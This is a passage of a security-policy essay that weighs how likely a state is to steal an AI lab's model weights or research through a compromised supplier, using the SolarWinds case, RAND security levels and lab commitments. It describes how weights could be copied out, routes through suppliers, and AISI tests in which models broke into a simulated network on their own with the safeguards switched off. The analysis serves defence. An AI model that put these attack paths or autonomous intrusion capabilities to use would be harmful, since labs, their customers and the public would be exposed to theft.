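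A short calculation shows how much the silence should change anyone's mind. Let *q* be the probability a person gave to such a theft before looking at the public record, and *d* the chance that it would be public by now if it had happened. After finding no case, the person should lower the estimate to

*q*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *qd*).

If *q* is 20%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the estimate falls to about 2% when *d* is 90% and to 11% when *d* is 50%. If a state instead entered five labs, and each had the same 1% chance of tracing the intrusion as in the rough calculation for Orion's victims, *d* is about 5% and the estimate falls only to 19%. The labs may well be better at tracing intrusions than the average Orion customer, but two of them learned from outside researchers about weaknesses they had not fixed themselves.

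*d* also depends on whether a lab discloses what it detects. OpenAI had a practical reason to announce each of the three incidents it disclosed itself. One involved customers' personal data, and the other two required Mac users to update their apps. Customers would not need to do anything if someone copied a model's weights. Woollacott's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* describes an earlier intrusion, apparently without a supplier's involvement, that became public through press reports the following year. A lab that discovered a theft by a foreign intelligence service might also have to keep quiet while the authorities investigated.

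Cases could also stay hidden because suppliers don't disclose them. WorkOS, Northflank and Trigger.dev, which sell services to software developers, disclosed hacks in early November 2026 (Arghire, 2026, *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*). A lab that uses such a company may depend on it for the first warning, as Uber depended on Fireworks, and the public then depends on the lab to disclose the breach.

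The six incidents are also a poor guide to which labs have been affected by vendor breaches. OpenAI appears in four of them and Google DeepMind and Meta in none, but OpenAI published three of its four cases itself, so part of the difference may be that it discloses more. It hired outside investigators after both package attacks, but its posts give their conclusions in a few sentences and include none of the underlying logs. The most useful missing evidence about selection is what the attackers did with their access, specifically whether they looked at who each victim was and whether they treated an AI lab differently from anyone else. Nobody has published anything comparable to the SUNBURST DNS records for any of these six incidents.

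## How far the SolarWinds case carries over to AI labs

The argument that a frontier AI lab should expect an intrusion of the SolarWinds kind has four premises and a conclusion:

1. States want what the labs hold.
2. Labs let in software, staff or credentials from many suppliers.
3. A state can compromise a supplier and wait.
4. Among that supplier's customers, the state goes after the ones it values most.
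5. A lab therefore runs a greater risk than the supplier's average customer.

The SolarWinds case is very good evidence that a state can compromise a supplier and wait before exploiting the access, and fairly good evidence about how it chooses which of the supplier's customers to spy on. It provides almost no evidence about whether states want AI models.

### Testing the premises

The case that states want model weights rests mostly on incentives. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American policy research institute RAND, sets out this case, based partly on interviews with 32 experts. The weights are the end product of all the data, research and computing power that go into a model. Published estimates put the training cost of GPT-4 at $78 million and of Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million. A thief avoids that cost and needs only computers to run the model and knowledge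 of its architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights.

Foreign governments plausibly want AI labs' model weights, but the public evidence for this is thin. No state is publicly known to have stolen a lab's weights through a supplier. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay from a Washington think tank, names state hackers among the threats to American AI systems, but naming a threat doesn't show that anyone has acted on it. RAND counts at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral. Those leaks show that weights can get out, but they don't show that a foreign government wants them.

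AI labs' dependence on suppliers is much easier to establish. RAND divides supply-chain attacks on a lab into three kinds: through services and equipment the lab uses, through outside code it builds into its own, and through vendors that hold its information. The first kind includes attacks through AI chips, operating systems, chat software, printers and the wiring in the walls. Outside code often makes up most of an organisation's software. RAND uses SolarWinds as an example because the operation affected Microsoft, Intel and Cisco, which supply many AI companies. The vendor breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 and 2026 are further evidence that labs depend on suppliers.

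The best-supported premise is that a state can compromise a supplier and wait, since the SVR did so for almost two years. AI complicates this because models go out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and the much stronger GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A spy who spent thirteen months preparing, as the SVR probably did inside SolarWinds, would find the original target obsolete. But a spy who keeps access to a lab can copy the next model too, so fast progress makes lasting access more valuable and any one stolen copy less so.

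The Orion operators seemed to prefer technology firms and public bodies, although they also selected a window maker and some test machines. Which customers are valuable depends on the attacker. The 3CX hackers wanted cryptocurrency and would presumably have ignored an AI lab unless it held some. So the selectivity seen in the Orion case supports the conclusion about AI labs only if the attacker is a state that already wants what labs have.

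If all four premises hold, such a state is more likely to select a lab than an average customer. Whether the lab also loses more depends on its defences, which the argument does not cover. FireEye, for example, was an attractive target, but it was also the victim that exposed the operation.

### Why 0.6% is the wrong figure for a lab

The Orion operators selected roughly 0.6% of the organisations that may have installed the backdoor. That figure is an average over customers the operators wanted and thousands they did not, so it is a poor estimate of a particular customer's risk if its supplier is compromised.

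A rough adjustment shows how much the average can hide. The chance that the operators selected an exposed technology firm was

0.6% × (technology firms' share of selected organisations) ÷ (their share of exposed organisations).

Nearly half of the victims Microsoft listed were in information technology. Nobody has published the sector's share of exposed organisations, but if it was 10%, about 3% of exposed IT organisations were victims (0.6% × 0.5 ÷ 0.1), which is five times the average for all exposed organisations. If the share was 5%, the figure rises to about 6%. Both figures are still averages that include Microsoft and every small IT contractor that ran Orion.

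An agency that wants to get into a particular lab may also start with that lab and look for a supplier that serves it. RAND cites a Yahoo News report that the attackers behind Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz, first attacked five of the plant's vendors. When attackers have picked a customer in advance, the chance that they select it after compromising its supplier is close to 100%.

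The 0.6% figure can also be too high for an AI lab. It applies only to organisations that installed Orion, so a lab that never did had no risk from that backdoor. An agency interested only in diplomats would probably rank an AI lab below the average customer. A lab's risk could therefore be almost anything, depending mainly on whether the agency wants what the lab has.

### The arithmetic of many suppliers

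The 0.6% also concerns a single supplier, and a lab has many. Suppose that a lab has 200 suppliers, that each has a 0.5% chance of being compromised in a given year, and that these events are independent. All three are assumptions for illustration. The chance that at least one supplier is compromised during the year is

1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. It falls to 18% if each supplier has a 0.1% chance of being compromised, and it is 22% with only 50 suppliers at 0.5% each. No lab publishes a full list of its suppliers, and nobody has a reliable yearly rate of compromise for them.

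The least realistic assumption is that suppliers are compromised independently of one another. They share cloud hosts, login services and open-source libraries, so one intrusion can lead to several others. If each supplier's annual risk stays at 0.5%, this clustering lowers the chance of at least one compromise in a year, but when one does happen, many suppliers may be compromised at once. In the extreme case, where either all 200 suppliers are compromised or none are, the chance of any compromise in a year is only 0.5%, but it would affect all 200.

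The calculation shows that a lab can vet every supplier fairly well and still expect at least one to be compromised. It shows much less about theft from the lab itself, because it counts any intrusion at any supplier, including a criminal stealing a catering company's invoices.

### From a compromised supplier to stolen weights

After a supplier is compromised, several more conditions must hold before an attacker can steal a lab's weights. In the example above, the lab can expect one compromised supplier a year on average. Assume a 10% chance that the intruder works for a state that wants the weights, a 50% chance of getting from the supplier into the lab's network, a 10% chance of getting from there to the weights, and a 50% chance of copying them out before someone stops it. Multiplying these gives a 0.25% chance of theft a year, compared with a 63% chance that at least one supplier is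 compromised. Doubling all four probabilities raises the chance of theft to 4%. The true values are unknown, so the example only shows how quickly the chance shrinks and how much the answer depends on guesses.

Getting from the lab's ordinary network to the weights is probably the hardest step. Outside researchers reached Anthropic's HR systems and part of OpenAI's main code repository in 2026, but neither held weights. Some suppliers would save an intruder several steps, though, because a monitoring product like Orion may have accounts on the machines that run the models. The number of suppliers with such access therefore matters more than the total number, and a lab could reduce its risk a good deal by cutting off ten that have it.

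The size of the weights also protects them. RAND noted in 2024 that leading models took up terabytes of storage, which makes copying easier to notice or prevent. A two-terabyte model takes about 44 hours to send at 100 megabits a second, but 185 days if the lab's hardware limits outgoing traffic from the storage system to one megabit a second. Spies as patient as the SVR might accept that delay, but they would have to stay hidden for six months, and a better model might be out before they finished.

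Isolation is harder than this suggests, because labs earn money by letting customers use their models over the internet. The machines that serve customers need a usable copy of the weights, so a lab cannot keep every copy offline. Extra copies are another weakness. In *Security*, an undated talk posted by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this was likely to become less common. A copy on a laptop would lose most of the protection that size and isolation give, since any supplier whose software ran on that laptop might be able to reach it.

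### Easier prizes than weights

A spy agency might not try to steal an AI lab's model weights at all. Most of what the SVR is known to have taken from technology firms was email, source code and credentials, which are small, easy to copy and spread over many ordinary systems. At an AI lab, the same kinds of material contain the research behind the models.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways to steal the techniques and design know-how that make AI models better. This knowledge is spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's memories, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. RAND considers it "far harder to contain" than model weights, which a lab can keep in a few places.

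A SolarWinds-style operation is less likely to end in stolen weights if the lab keeps them isolated. But even a lab that isolates its weights perfectly may use outside suppliers for its email, chat and code, and an attacker could reach its research through them. A state with its own AI researchers might get more lasting value from a rival's methods than from one finished model, because it could apply the methods to its own models, while a state without such researchers would probably prefer weights it could run as they are. The record so far supports predicting theft of research material through a supplier more than theft of weights.

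### The SVR's interests and the limits of one case

In 2020 the SVR was largely interested in government targets, and it may have targeted technology firms mainly for the access they gave. Neither motive requires an interest in AI. The SolarWinds case is therefore evidence of what a capable agency can do, but evidence that an agency would want to target AI labs has to come from elsewhere.

The SVR's interest in firms that gave it access to their customers does carry over, because AI labs are becoming firms of that kind. IFP describes AI as rapidly integrating into America's economy, defence and critical infrastructure. A lab whose product reads a ministry's documents is a trusted vendor, and the SVR might target it for the same reasons it targeted Mimecast. It would then be looking for customers' data and login keys, and might have little interest in the model weights.

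A single case is also a weak basis for prediction. SolarWinds is famous because it was unusually large and because FireEye found it, so it may be a poor guide to typical operations. The other vendor compromises, including CCleaner and DAEMON Tools, support the general pattern of infecting many customers and then pursuing only a few, but none is known to have targeted an AI lab.

RAND argues that the public record understates the danger. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders can't check this claim, and it could support almost any estimate, so it is a reason for wide uncertainty more than for a high estimate.

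### What changes if AI agents do the hands-on work

In 2020 the SVR needed people to work by hand inside each network, and a shortage of them was one likely reason, after secrecy, that it entered so few networks. AI agents could remove that limit. The best public evidence is *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range*, published on 1 December 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models. A cyber range is a simulated network that a model has to break into on its own.

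Zero Energy, one of AISI's cyber test ranges, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, so it is a fair stand-in for part of an AI lab. In AISI's earlier ranges, the designers planted a weak route for models to find. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes Zero Energy as a network with no planted route, whose designers modelled likely threats and put it through a security review. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's NCSC reviewed the design (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

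| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never succeeded | – | – |

No person helped the models during the runs. Both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses about the network and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives a careful account of the limits:

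- AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use.
- The network had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding, so the test did not measure whether the models could stay hidden.
- It was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold would.

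The setup error weakens the result as a test of breaking in from outside but makes it more relevant to SolarWinds, because a backdoored update also gives an intruder a foothold inside the network. An Orion server would often have provided credentials as well.

Entering all 18,000 organisations that may have installed the Orion backdoor would have cost about $3 million in model use, at $168 a network. Real networks are larger and have defenders, so the true cost might be ten times that or more, but a major intelligence service could afford even $30 million. On this evidence, a shortage of skilled intruders will not limit attackers to a small selection of targets for much longer.

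The need for secrecy might still make attackers selective. AISI's test shows that *c*, the cost of the work in the earlier rule *v* > *c* + *pL*, has fallen a long way. The test gives no estimate of *p*, the added chance of discovery, because nobody was trying to catch the models. If *p* is close to the 1% assumed earlier, entering thousands of networks would still make discovery practically certain.

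*L*, the value of the access that discovery would end, could fall too, and this may matter more. The SVR had spent well over a year on its access through Orion, so it had good reason to protect it. If AI agents can find and compromise a new supplier in a few weeks, losing access to one is less of a setback, and an agency might become less careful. It is unclear whether they can. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, describes tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top category, Elite.

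Agents would probably also make selection more accurate. A model could look up each of the 18,000 network names and would be unlikely to mistake a window maker for Microsoft. This would hurt an AI lab even if the total number of victims stayed at a hundred, because the lab could no longer hope that an overworked operator would miss its name on a long list.

How soon a state could work this way depends on which models it can get. OpenAI's safeguards apply to anyone using its models in the normal way, but anyone can run open-weight models without such limits. Open-weight models trail the leading models on cyber tasks. AISI measured the gap at 6 to 10 months in 2025 and later found that it had narrowed, though it cautioned that this was not a prediction about whether open models would match the most recent jumps in ability.

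The attacks defenders now see are less advanced than AISI's test. The NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used cheap open models or illegal resellers of commercial ones, and exploited only familiar weaknesses. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to raise attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but not to change their goals much. This suggests states will mostly use agents against the targets they already had.

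The one likely exception is GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI rates as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest tier in its own framework. Under that framework, a model can reach this tier by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Astra's weights, with the safeguards removed, would be unusually useful to an intelligence service. The AISI result therefore strengthens the weakest premise in the argument, that states want what labs hold, because it gives even an agency with no interest in AI research a reason to want a model.

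### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) for model weights, each matched to a stronger attacker than the one before. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it and addresses suppliers.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main measures on suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Check that software is reputable before using it |
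| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Review vendors' security |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Keep an inventory of software; require suppliers' security to match the lab's own |
| SL4 | Leading state groups in their standard operations | Run only approved applications; require all software to meet level 3 of the SLSA build framework |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Use software and hardware only from inside the company or from extremely reliable sources |

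SolarWinds is a useful test of these measures. The company would have passed the reputation check at SL1, since it supplied much of the American government. A review of its security at SL2 might have found the weak remote access that one of its engineers had complained about, but a questionnaire could easily have missed it. The SLSA requirement at SL4 covers the build process, where SUNSPOT inserted the backdoor, and might have exposed the tampering. The SL5 rule would probably have kept a product like Orion out of the protected network.

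The SL3 requirement that suppliers be as secure as the lab is the most ambitious of these, because it becomes stricter as the lab's own security level rises. A lab that wanted to resist a foreign intelligence service would need suppliers that could do the same. Few makers of forum software or web analytics could meet that standard, and a lab has little power to force them to. In practice, it would have to block most suppliers from reaching anything important.

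RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. With several layers, an intruder who gets through one by compromising a supplier still faces the others. This only works if the layers come from different suppliers. If a lab buys its login system, monitoring and network controls from one vendor, an intruder who compromises that vendor could get through all three.

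It is unclear which of RAND's security levels a defense against the Orion operation would require. SL4 covers the kind of operation that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 times a year, and SL5 covers the handful they care about most. The SVR's long effort inside SolarWinds looks like an SL5 operation, while its activity at many individual customers looks closer to SL4. A customer could therefore have prepared for an SL4 operation and still been exposed to an SL5 operation through a supplier that was prepared for neither.

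RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. The experts it consulted disagreed sharply about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

Work on SL5 has continued since. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built centres for running models, with hardware that lets data flow in only one direction and strict separation between the parts of the system. The trade-off is limited connectivity and fixed software. Fixed software would particularly help against a SolarWinds-style attack, because a centre that rarely installs updates is less likely to install a compromised one, but ordinary flaws would also go unfixed for longer. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*,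 from 2026, is a first attempt at detailed requirements. A lab would still have to build something that meets these designs and standards.

### What labs have promised

Anthropic's published policy shows how a security commitment can leave out the most relevant attacker, a state. Under its 2025 rules, Anthropic would check whether models covered by its ASL-3 security standard were "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal the weights. Until May 2025, the standard excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic then extended the exclusion to sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state.

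Anthropic's 2025 rule covered theft by non-state attackers, whatever route they used. If a criminal gang had stolen the weights through a supplier, Anthropic would have failed its own standard, but if the SVR had done so, Anthropic might still have met it. The limit was honest, given RAND's view of what was possible, but meeting the standard gave little assurance against an operation like SolarWinds.

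Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, separates the company's recommendations for the industry from a roadmap of its own plans, and provides for regular risk reports with outside review. The separation is reasonable if the strongest protections need government help, because a company can't credibly promise those alone. But the separation also makes it harder for outsiders to say which commitment Anthropic had broken if its security failed against a state attacker.

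OpenAI's known steps on supplier security came after breaches. It began wider reviews of its vendors' security after the Mixpanel breach and introduced controls on new software packages after the Axios breach. RAND's scheme places vendor reviews at SL2, the level meant for opportunistic attackers. When OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra after preliminary tests, it expanded testing of its safeguards and security controls. Testing a lab's own controls is useful, but it can't show whether a supplier's build server has been compromised.

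### What outside evaluators add

Outsiders usually have to rely on a lab's own account of how well it protects its weights. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it lets evaluators see the information and report their conclusions. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

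Reviewers with this kind of access can disagree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the redactions mattered to the findings.

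That review covered AI systems speeding up AI research, and an evaluator skilled at judging that may know little about build servers. The same arrangement could be very useful for supplier risk if an evaluator with the right expertise asked how many copies of the weights exist, which vendors' software runs on the machines that hold them, and how long the lab keeps its logs. Outsiders can't answer any of those questions now, and the answers would be better evidence of a lab's exposure than any figure taken from SolarWinds.

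Evaluators also increase the number of outsiders with inside access. Anthropic supplies METR's equipment and workspace, which should keep more of Anthropic's secrets off METR's own systems. But a spy seeking those secrets could now also target METR's six employees.
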